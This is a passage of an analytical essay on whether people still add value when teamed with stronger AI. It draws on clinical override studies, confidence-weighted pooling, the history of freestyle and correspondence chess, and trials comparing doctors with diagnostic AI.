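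Giving the AI less weight can help when it is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, because this limits the damage from double-counting. But it also lowers the replacement threshold, the level of ability above which the AI does better alone. With 50% overlap and complete correlation neglect, halving a person's trust from the proper level lowers this threshold from 1.62 to 1.41 times the person's ability. The right amount of trust therefore changes as the AI improves, and people who keep the habits that protected them from a poor AI will be held back.

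### Who is right when they disagree?

It is easier to see what a person can contribute on yes-or-no questions, because whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one is right. For example, a person might be right 80% of the time and make errors that are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
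| 80% | 16% of cases | 16% of cases | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| 98% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 8% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but with the best AI, a person who always insists on their own answer will be wrong in more than nine out of ten disagreements. Correlated errors make this worse. With a 90% accurate AI, an error correlation of 0.5 reduces the share of cases that only the person gets right from 8% to 2%.

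*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives the exact condition for synergy. It assumes that when the two partners agree, their shared answer is the final decision, but it assumes nothing about how either one reasons. If the AI is more accurate, there is synergy if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. If the person is more accurate, their decisions to defer to the AI must be right more often than wrong. The proof is mostly counting, since each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's score and each mistaken one removes one.

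The paper checks this against seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. An override means a clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer. The last column follows from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
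| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, the three in which the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only 12 images. The assumption about agreement also fails in that study, since the clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had just agreed with.

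The researchers explain the other four results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different problem, which is that clinicians too often rejected the AI's correct answers. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time, compared with about 80% in the X-ray and colorectal studies.

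These clinicians, like the ChatBench workers, did worse than the AI mainly because they stuck with their own mistakes. Seven studies with different tasks can't show what the same clinicians would do as an AI improved, and five of the seven used a simulated AI. But the studies suggest that telling people to be more sceptical of AI would not have brought these teams up to the AI's level.

### Letting a formula decide

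If people weigh the AI's advice badly, a formula could do it for them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model how well any such formula could do. Both partners answer a yes-or-no question and state their confidence, which comes from a normally distributed signal. Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that once the correlation between the partners' errors reaches a threshold, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner. They put this threshold at roughly the partners' accuracy when both are equally accurate and do little better than guessing. The threshold is lower when there are more possible answers, at about 0.19 for 16.

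These thresholds are doubtful. According to the paper, two partners with 80% accuracy can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But its formula, which it restricts to accuracies near 50%, gives a threshold of 3.2 for that case, and no correlation can exceed 1. The house-price calculation suggests that two equally good partners gain from averaging whenever their errors are not perfectly correlated. A rule that uses both partners' confidence levels can do much the same with yes-or-no answers, so it is hard to see why the threshold would be below 1.

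Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual team accuracy across 4,000 human-AI pairs that classified images. This is good evidence that their model captures what makes some teams better than others, but the correlation could be this high even if the model put the threshold in the wrong place.

A weaker version of the claim is true. If a person makes every mistake the AI makes, no way of choosing between their answers can beat the AI. When the person is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, their errors then have a correlation of about 0.67. Guo and colleagues also exclude discussion, in which two partners may reach an answer that neither started with.

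The strongest evidence that people can still help a better AI comes from a formula of this kind. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Patterns* in 2025) combined neuroscientists' judgments with those of language models that were already more accurate. The task was to predict the results of experiments by picking the real version of a published abstract over one with altered results. The 171 experts gave 503 usable answers on 100 pairs of abstracts.

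The models were three sizes of Llama 2. Each chose the version that it found less surprising as a piece of text, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. Yáñez and colleagues then fed the answers into a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For two partners the evidence is

evidence = b_0 + b_H·x_H + b_M·x_M

Here x_H and x_M are the person's and the model's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. For each pair of abstracts, the method fits the weights b to the other 99 pairs and then predicts the answer, so that answer never affects the weights used to predict it.

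Adding a person improved every model and every combination of models, but this depended on using everyone's confidence ratings. When the researchers used only the answers, teams with a person no longer reliably beat those without one. The experts were right on 82% of their high-confidence answers but only 63% of their low-confidence ones. They also found different abstracts difficult than the models did. The formula could therefore follow the person mainly on cases where the person was likely to be right, which the clinicians found hard to do.

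In a second test, on blurred and distorted images, adding a person also improved the performance of image classifiers that were mostly better than people. Confidence made no difference in that test. Both results are strong evidence that the weaker partner can have useful information. If so, the losses in ordinary experiments may come largely from how people combine the answers.

### Is this still a person in the loop?

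The experts in this study supplied one input to a formula. They never saw the models' answers and didn't make the final decision. The combination achieved synergy, but not in the usual arrangement, where the person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

Pooling is a sensible way to use what people know when the aim is accuracy. But it doesn't ensure that someone responsible can stop a bad decision, because a confident AI's answer can outweigh the person's. This result therefore offers little support for plans that rely on people to check AI. The formula also needs past cases with known answers, and someone would have to fit the weights again for each new AI.

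A person can also make better decisions than a formula. Kong and colleagues tried a similar method on the ChatBench data by simulating a rule that chose between the worker and the AI based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With Llama, this rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The researchers think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

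### Would the gain survive a better AI?

Yáñez and colleagues expected that people might have nothing to add if their AI partner was much stronger, so they chose models that were not the best available and a version of the test on which the models' lead was smaller. They acknowledge that this problem may become more common as models improve. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the gap between people and the best models is probably much wider now.

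The simulated ChatBench rule gives some idea of what happens with GPT-4o, where the gap is large. The rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. This better weighting recovered most of the loss but produced no synergy, because GPT-4o alone was still slightly more accurate, at 88.4%.

In theory, a small gain could survive. The figures below assume normally distributed evidence (as Kong and colleagues do), a perfect formula, and a person who is right 70% of the time, about as often as the neuroscientists.

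| AI alone | Best combination, unrelated errors | Best combination, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

If the errors in their evidence are unrelated, the person still removes about one in seven of the mistakes made by an AI that is 99% accurate, which could be worth paying for where mistakes have very serious consequences. But a correlation of just 0.2 removes almost all of that gain, while the same correlation removes only half of the gain when the AI is 80% accurate. Completely unrelated errors are unlikely in most fields, because people and language models learn from many of the same books and papers. Researchers would also need thousands of cases with known answers to detect a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, and a newer AI would probably be available by the time they had collected them.

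## How did the human-computer advantage in chess rise and fade?

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing as teams. In 2005, at the first large tournament that admitted both teams and engines (the programs that choose chess moves), the teams did better, and they continued to do better until at least 2014. By 2017 an engine could finish ahead of every team. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move, almost every game now ends in a draw, so the results can't show whether the person still adds anything.

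### From León to the first freestyle tournament

Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first advanced chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and they tied 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León events of 1999 to 2001 and lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. These matches can't show synergy, because the human-computer teams played only each other and never an engine alone.

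In freestyle chess tournaments, entrants could use engines, databases, books or grandmasters. Some let an engine play by itself, which made it possible to compare human-computer teams with engines alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, known as the PAL/CSS events after the sponsor and the German magazine that ran them.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference D between two players' ratings:

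expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 40 points above their opponent is expected to score 56% of the available points. The expected score is 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. A player rated 1,000 points below their opponent should score about one point in 300 games.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle chess tournament, playing as ZackS. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), and some grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points higher. The pair used four commercial engines on three ordinary PCs. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had engines and the help of a colleague rated above 2600.

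They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among the engines. They each analysed different lines, then compared the engines' evaluations of the promising ones. They knew how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they prepared openings for particular opponents. In the game that decided the final, they followed an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and after sixteen moves they had more time on the clock than at the start.

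Kasparov's law about good process, which he set out in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books), is based on this result. The result is weaker evidence than it seems. ZackS won the final narrowly, with one win and three draws, and Cramton and Stephen were weak only at unaided chess. Stephen told ChessBase, in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, so he was probably among the most experienced entrants at the skill the tournament tested.

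The team's win goes against the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, in which teams did worse than the AI when the AI was the stronger partner. Any of the team's engines would have easily beaten either of its human players, yet the team finished ahead of every engine that played alone. Part of the gain may have come from having several engines to compare. A program that picked the most popular move among three engines might have produced some of that gain without any people.

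The favourite had been Hydra, a purpose-built machine that the PAL Group was developing. Its operators told ChessBase that a 16-processor version played with no human involvement and a 32-processor version played with some. The 16-processor version scored 3.5 out of 8. The 32-processor version, which they had installed two days earlier and not fully tested, scored 4. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with engines, and the only engine playing alone at that stage lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a titled player with a computer was generally much stronger than even vastly superior hardware alone.

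### Lone engines won the heats and teams won the finals

Less than a year later, that conclusion looked premature. In spring 2006 the new engine Rybka, running alone on an ordinary PC, won the main stage of the second event with 7.5 points out of 8, according to *Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006). Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, both reported on these events and played in them.

Of the 146 entrants, nearly 100 were centaurs and 24 let an engine play throughout. Each group supplied four of the eight finalists, so engines playing alone were about four times as likely as centaurs to reach the final. Many centaurs may well have played worse than their engines would have alone. The games, at 45 minutes a side plus five seconds a move, were also faster than the year before, which Nickel thought might have helped the engines. Centaurs had to analyse for eight hours a day without a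 break, and some gave up during the tournament and let their engines take over.

An entrant from Abu Dhabi called Zorchamp then won the final with Hydra, by now running on 64 processors. It is still unclear whether a team or a machine won, so the win shouldn't count as evidence for either side. The count of four lone engines among the finalists is correct only if it includes Zorchamp. But that autumn Nickel, in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reported widespread rumours that Zorchamp used Hydra together with other engines, as a centaur would. He had no details, because Zorchamp kept his methods secret. He was sure only that Zorchamp played his own favourite openings and ignored the opening book that Hydra's grandmaster had written. A person therefore probably chose the openings, and may have done much more.

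In at least four of the eight events, a lone engine won or shared first place in the qualifying stage.

| Event | Best lone engine in qualifying | Winner of the final |
|---|---|---|
| Second, spring 2006 | First, 7.5 out of 8 | Zorchamp, with Hydra |
| Third, summer 2006 | Shared first, 6.5 out of 8 | Team of Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author |
| Fourth, autumn 2006 | First, 6.5 out of 8 | Xakru, a Czech team |
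| Sixth, summer 2007 | First | Rajlich's team again |

Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the 32-processor machine that won the 2007 qualifier came only sixth in the final. Teams or single centaurs also won the other four events. Having written the engine may have helped Rajlich win his two titles, but nobody else in the table had that advantage.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference between the qualifying stage and the finals. In the qualifying stage, entrants learned who they would play shortly before each round. In a final, they knew every opponent in advance. Nickel observed that engines playing alone always had a hard time in finals against people who had prepared for them.

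### Were the teams' moves better?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measured the quality of the moves directly. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the newer engine Stockfish 4 to evaluate 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by lone computers in the same years. He measured how often each player chose the same move as Stockfish, the average size of the player's errors, and that average adjusted for lopsided positions, where players make larger errors.

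Freestyle entrants had 8 of the top 10 performances on the first measure, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They would have had about half if both groups had played equally well. On both error measures, they had slightly fewer than half of the top places.

The errors matter more for results, because a player may lose nothing by choosing Stockfish's second choice, while one large error can lose the game. The comparison of errors was a little unfair to the teams, however. The best lone computers played in test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game plus some seconds per move. The freestyle group also covered entire tournaments, including people who had let an engine play alone. Regan's data are therefore consistent with a small lead for the teams or no lead.

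The economist Tyler Cowen, whose 2013 book *Average Is Over* presented freestyle chess as a model for future work, also had doubts by then. He found it increasingly hard to see any major advantage for human-computer teams over engines alone, and didn't expect a significant one to last much longer.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The best direct comparison comes from a tournament the following year, which its director described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Thirty entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round they chose whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Sixteen always played as centaurs and two always used an engine alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and engines had played each other 96 times.

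| Centaurs' games | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Against the Abu Dhabi engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The centaurs' overall score of 53.5 to 42.5 corresponds to a lead of 40 Elo points. With only 96 games, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +84, which narrowly includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. The centaurs also happened to play White more often, which gave them the advantage of moving first in more games. Weighting both colours equally reduces their lead to about 31 points.

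Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening, and almost vanished when they gained no edge from it. But the engines also won mostly with White (9 of their 13 wins). The centaurs scored better with it, taking 65% of the points to the engines' 56%.

Centaurs scored only 50% in 30 games against Zorchamp's privately owned engine, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful machines with 16 and 20 processor cores. If that result is typical, better hardware could already replace the human partner. But 30 games are too few to be sure. Centaurs scored 58% against all the other engines, and a true rate of 58% could easily produce a 50% score over 30 games.

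Anson Williams and his helpers, who played as Intagrand, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points out of 29, one point ahead of the runner-up, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Williams had also won the seventh PAL/CSS event in 2007. Repeat winners like him suggest that some people were better than others at working with engines.

Nickel describes what these people did during a game:

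- They chose openings that led to positions where engines went wrong, and targeted the known weaknesses of the engine they were facing.
- They decided which moves deserved a long think.
- They ran several engines and investigated where these disagreed.
- They picked between moves that the engines rated as equal, using what they knew about similar positions.

Human-computer teams spent time entering their moves by hand. They sometimes made clerical errors, and they interrupted analysis that might have found a better move. An engine playing alone could calculate during the opponent's turn and often reply at once.

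In one game from round nine, Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen check because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. His opponent, William Fuller, saw the danger because he was running the engine Komodo, which had found the move within three and a half minutes. When Nickel later tested the position, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes even to begin to rank the check above other moves. Comparing engines could therefore decide a game, although a faster computer would have found the same move.

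### Engines pull ahead

Later in 2014, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tried to make up for a weaker engine. He and Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050, played four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. Naroditsky recounts in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that they lost three and drew one. The team therefore scored 0.5 points out of four, less than the 0.8 that Rybka alone would be expected to score based on the ratings.

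His notes show that he trusted Rybka too much at some points and too little at others. In the first game he made the decisive mistake on its advice. In the second he quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly rated highly, and in the third he rejected its correct recommendation. He drew the last game by seeing something the engines missed. He played his favourite opening despite Rybka's low evaluation of it and reached a blocked position that Stockfish misjudged.

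The top engines gained about 240 rating points in the six years between Rybka 3 and Stockfish 5, or 40 a year. A skilled person working with an engine in 2014 therefore added only about as much strength as one year of engine development.

The order reversed in 2017, when an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur, an experienced player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third after finishing seventh in 2014. One tournament with unequal hardware doesn't prove that people had become a handicap, but no comparable result at this speed of play has favoured centaurs since.

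### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence players have far more time to think, which should help the human partner. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines. Before engines were strong, its championships produced many wins. Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd ICCF World Championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. Three others had the same score, and he beat them by a quarter of a point on a tie-break. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. The table in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) shows that 17 of the 136 games had a winner, and that one player lost 13 of those. The other 16 finalists drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves.

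In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, no one won a game by outplaying an opponent. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins occurred because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died suddenly during the event. The ten players who gained a point this way became joint world champions. The next final started with 15 players because the federation couldn't find 17 qualified people willing to take part.

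Nickel (2025) reported in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. He was about to test a scoring system that gives extra credit for a draw with more pieces left.

### Useless, or just invisible?

Chess appears to be a draw with perfect play, so two players who both come close to perfection will nearly always draw, even if one of them understands the position better.

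In 2014, centaurs won 24 of the 37 games that had a winner, or 65%. If they still won 65% of such games but 98% of all games were draws, they would score 50.3%. That is a lead of only 2 Elo points, which would take more than 2,000 games to distinguish from chance. Even if they won every game that had a winner, they would lead by just 7 points.

So the draws don't show whether people are useful, because everyone in these events is a centaur. Edwards dismisses the idea that a casual observer running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the top players. "Were it so simple, let them prove it," he writes. Entering a lone engine would be a good test, but the federation's finals don't include one. A fairer test would start from positions that already favour one side and have the centaur and the engine play each position from both sides. Draws would then be less common, so any difference would be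 easier to see.

Edwards makes the best case that people still mattered in recent years. In a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, he prepared a bishop move that engines rated poorly for days because it seemed to lose a piece. After he made them analyse several moves further, they rated it as winning. Edwards had written a book about the bishop sacrifice that made the idea work. He thinks people still plan better than engines when the pawns are locked and the pieces have to manoeuvre for a long time.

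But most of his winning examples come from before neural networks transformed the engines around 2020. In the 32nd final he tried a long plan of this kind against Sergey Osipov and believed he could force its next stage. But that stage needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, so he chose another path and still drew. In his journal article, he describes slow manoeuvring as the main hope people have left.

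### Which human skills mattered?

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch (2023) compared results in ordinary, centaur and engine chess. They found that skill at ordinary chess stopped giving players an advantage once they had engines. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ordinary chess skill.

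This supports Kasparov's law, since a lower-rated player who understands engines can beat a grandmaster who doesn't. But even if no one improves an engine's play, some people can still use it better than others because they spoil its play less.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) used only computer programs to test whether a much weaker partner can contribute anything to a team. They paired two neural networks, Maia and Leela. Maia learned only from human games and imitates a strong amateur rated 1900. Leela learned by playing against itself and has a style unlike a human's. Neither looked ahead, and a third program, the selector, chose which of the two would play each move. The team played against Stockfish.

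The pair could gain a lot from each other because the human-like network sometimes had the better move, but it was hard to tell when. A selector with chess expertise found only a small part of these opportunities, and giving it more expertise soon stopped helping. A network that learned to select by trial and error, with no chess knowledge, did better. The experiment also included teams in which one partner was much stronger, and choosing between the partners' moves was even harder there.

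This agrees with the neuroscience study by Yáñez and colleagues, in which a formula made better use of the weaker partner than people usually do. But a large potential gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a selector that always picked the better of two moves would benefit from almost any partner that was occasionally right. Turning off Leela's search also made it much weaker than the engines that centaurs use, so it left more mistakes for Maia to correct.

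### Did the advantage last 15 or 20 years?

People with chess engines had a measured advantage over engines alone for about nine to twelve years, from 2005, when the large tournaments that could test it began, until sometime between 2014 and 2017. The popular estimate of 15 or 20 years, which Amodei's "centaur phase" echoes, is about right if the period starts with Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

Teams probably had the advantage before 2005. Kasparov recalled in his New York Review of Books essay that he was still tying matches with the best PC programs in 2003, and partners of similar strength have the most to gain from each other. How long people kept adding something after the AI overtook them is more useful for forecasting. They did so for roughly a decade in fast chess and perhaps several years longer in correspondence chess, where the draws make it impossible to name an end date.

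*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises a claim by the writer Gwern Branwen that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years before the person becomes a liability. Chess is roughly consistent with this, but it is only one case.

However long it lasted, the human-computer advantage in chess was a one-time gain. It shrank as engines improved, even though the best human-computer teams had years of practice and found out after every game whether they had won. A lasting acceleration would have required the teams to help improve the engines, and this happened a little. Hydra's operators told ChessBase that the 2005 tournament had helped them find and fix the engine's mistakes, and Rajlich played alongside the engine he was developing. But engines kept improving after the big freestyle events ended, and some of the strongest now learn by playing against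 themselves.

### Why chess may mislead

Because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, an engine can quickly play millions of games against itself and learn from each one. A medical AI can't run through millions of patients that way, and often nobody finds out whether its advice was right. People may remain useful for longer where feedback is slow or expensive.

The person in a human-computer chess team also has almost no information that the computer lacks, because nearly everything relevant is on the board. The main exception was knowledge of the opponent, and preparing for particular opponents was one of the things these teams did best. An engineer working with an AI can add much more if they know what the customer meant.

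Chess players also have a fixed goal, whereas scientists and companies often change theirs. A person who adds nothing to the execution might still choose better goals, but chess offers no evidence on whether they would.

One commenter on avturchin's post argued against generalising from games with limited options and full information to all human activity. Gwern replied that by that standard, Kasparov and Cowen should not have generalised either. He has a point, because the optimistic lesson about good process comes from the same few tournaments as the pessimistic one.

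Other features of chess may make it too hopeful a guide to human-AI teams elsewhere. Freestyle players were volunteers with a passion for engines, unlike most office workers. Engines also improved at a fairly steady rate for years, which gave people time to learn the weaknesses of each new version. In 2014, the human contribution was enough to keep a team ahead for a year, but where AI improves faster, a contribution of the same size would keep a team ahead for less time.

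## Do doctors and forecasters still add to what AI can do?

In three trials where doctors worked on written cases with an AI's help, the AI alone scored higher than they did. Professional forecasters had a large lead over the best AI systems in mid-2025 and were about level with them a year later, although mixing human and AI forecasts probably still helps. Doctors and forecasters may know things that the AI doesn't, unlike a chess player with an engine. That could keep them useful for longer than chess players were, but the scores in medicine don't show this so far.

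### Radiologists misused good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They read some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but was never given the histories. Five experienced chest specialists, who had access to the histories, provided the reference diagnoses.

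The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists had. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition is given a higher probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked.

Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' diagnosis. Their readings improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when the AI's estimate was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history improved their readings by about 4%.

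Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the evidence. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds before

A perfect reasoner would remove from the AI's evidence whatever they had already seen themselves, then give both terms a weight of one. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, close to the 28% that Kong and colleagues found among online workers. They also treated it as entirely new, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. They still made these mistakes after training that included 50 examples of the AI's output, and paying for accuracy made no significant difference.

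Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's advice. Much of what the radiologists added may have come from the clinical histories, which privacy law and logistics make hard to collect for training an AI. Today's general-purpose models can read a patient's notes, so radiologists could lose this advantage once a hospital gives the models access to them.

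### Written cases

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, tests written health advice. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. OpenAI also gave doctors its models' answers and asked them to write better ones. The doctors improved on answers from 2024 models but not on answers from April 2025 models.

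This study is the closest medical equivalent to the chess record because it repeats one test with successive versions of the AI. But most doctors don't work by writing long answers in a chat window, and OpenAI was evaluating its own models. A doctor who can't improve the text of an answer might still notice that it is wrong for a particular patient.

The *Nature Medicine* comment lists eight studies that compare doctors with language models, and three of them also scored doctors using the AI. Goh and colleagues ran two of these, one on diagnosis (2024) and one on management (2025), which means deciding what to do next for the patient. McDuff and colleagues (2025) ran the third, which used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions.

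| Trial | AI | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, diagnosis | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all three trials, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but no better than the AI alone. In the management trial, the gap between the team and the AI is small enough to be chance. In Goh's diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 gained two of a possible 18 points. The trials are small, with 20 to 92 doctors, and Goh's trials used only five or six cases each. But the models are old, and they were already ahead of the teams.

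The studies of newer models in the comment did not test human-AI teams. Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 patient-management problems, on which it scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. The gap was smaller on 76 real emergency-room cases, where o1 gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67% of the time and doctors did so 55% of the time.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, order tests and debate before settling on an answer. The cases unfold in steps, so the system has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth their cost.

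On 304 of the hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Doctors were right 22% of the time working from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On more typical cases from emergency admissions, the tool scored 80% and doctors 47%. These figures come from a Korean news report, Park (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

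This comparison is fairer to doctors than Microsoft's first one. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of these cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. As Margondai and colleagues point out, those 21 doctors were generalists, and Microsoft had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. In the new study, allowing references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, while the system's score is about the same as in 2025. The doctors are still generalists, however, and Park cites an objection from TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard.

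Microsoft reported no score for a doctor working with MAI-DxO, so the study can't show whether there is synergy. But we can roughly estimate how much a doctor could add from the published percentages. If the doctors' errors and the system's were unrelated, a doctor with references would be right and the system wrong on about 6% of the hardest cases, and the reverse would happen on 53%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would then raise the score from 83% to 89%. But a doctor who disagreed with the system would be right only about one time in ten, and would need some way to recognize those cases. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives 9% and 42%, so the doctor would be right in about one disagreement in six.

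Microsoft has also arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The published results come from a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not show how patients fared.

### Taking the history and examining the patient

In most of these tests, a doctor has already talked to the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them up as a case. A system that scores 83% on such cases might do much worse with a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

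But AI can now take a patient's history too. The *Nature Medicine* comment includes three studies in which Google's models interviewed actors playing patients, by text chat, and did better than primary care doctors. Tu and colleagues (2025) found that the AI's first diagnosis was right in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for the doctors. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, heart traces and documents, and found that the AI's top three diagnoses included the right one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the doctors. Liévin and colleagues (2026) followed patients over several visits, and judged 95% of the AI's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'.

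Text chat handicaps the doctors, who rarely work that way and could not hear patients' voices, see how they moved or examine them. Pressing on an abdomen or noticing that someone is short of breath gives a doctor evidence that the AI lacks, and theory predicts a lasting advantage for the team when the doctor has such evidence. None of the three trials with a doctor-and-AI arm tested this prediction, because their doctors only read about patients.

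Average accuracy also doesn't measure how severe the mistakes are. In the NOHARM test, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 31 language models advise on 100 real consultations, and the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. Models that did well on tests of medical knowledge were only moderately more likely to be safe. The trials above are too small to show whether doctors would catch such errors. Relying on their results also means assuming that doctors keep their own skill while using AI, which is disputed.

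### Professional forecasters lose their lead

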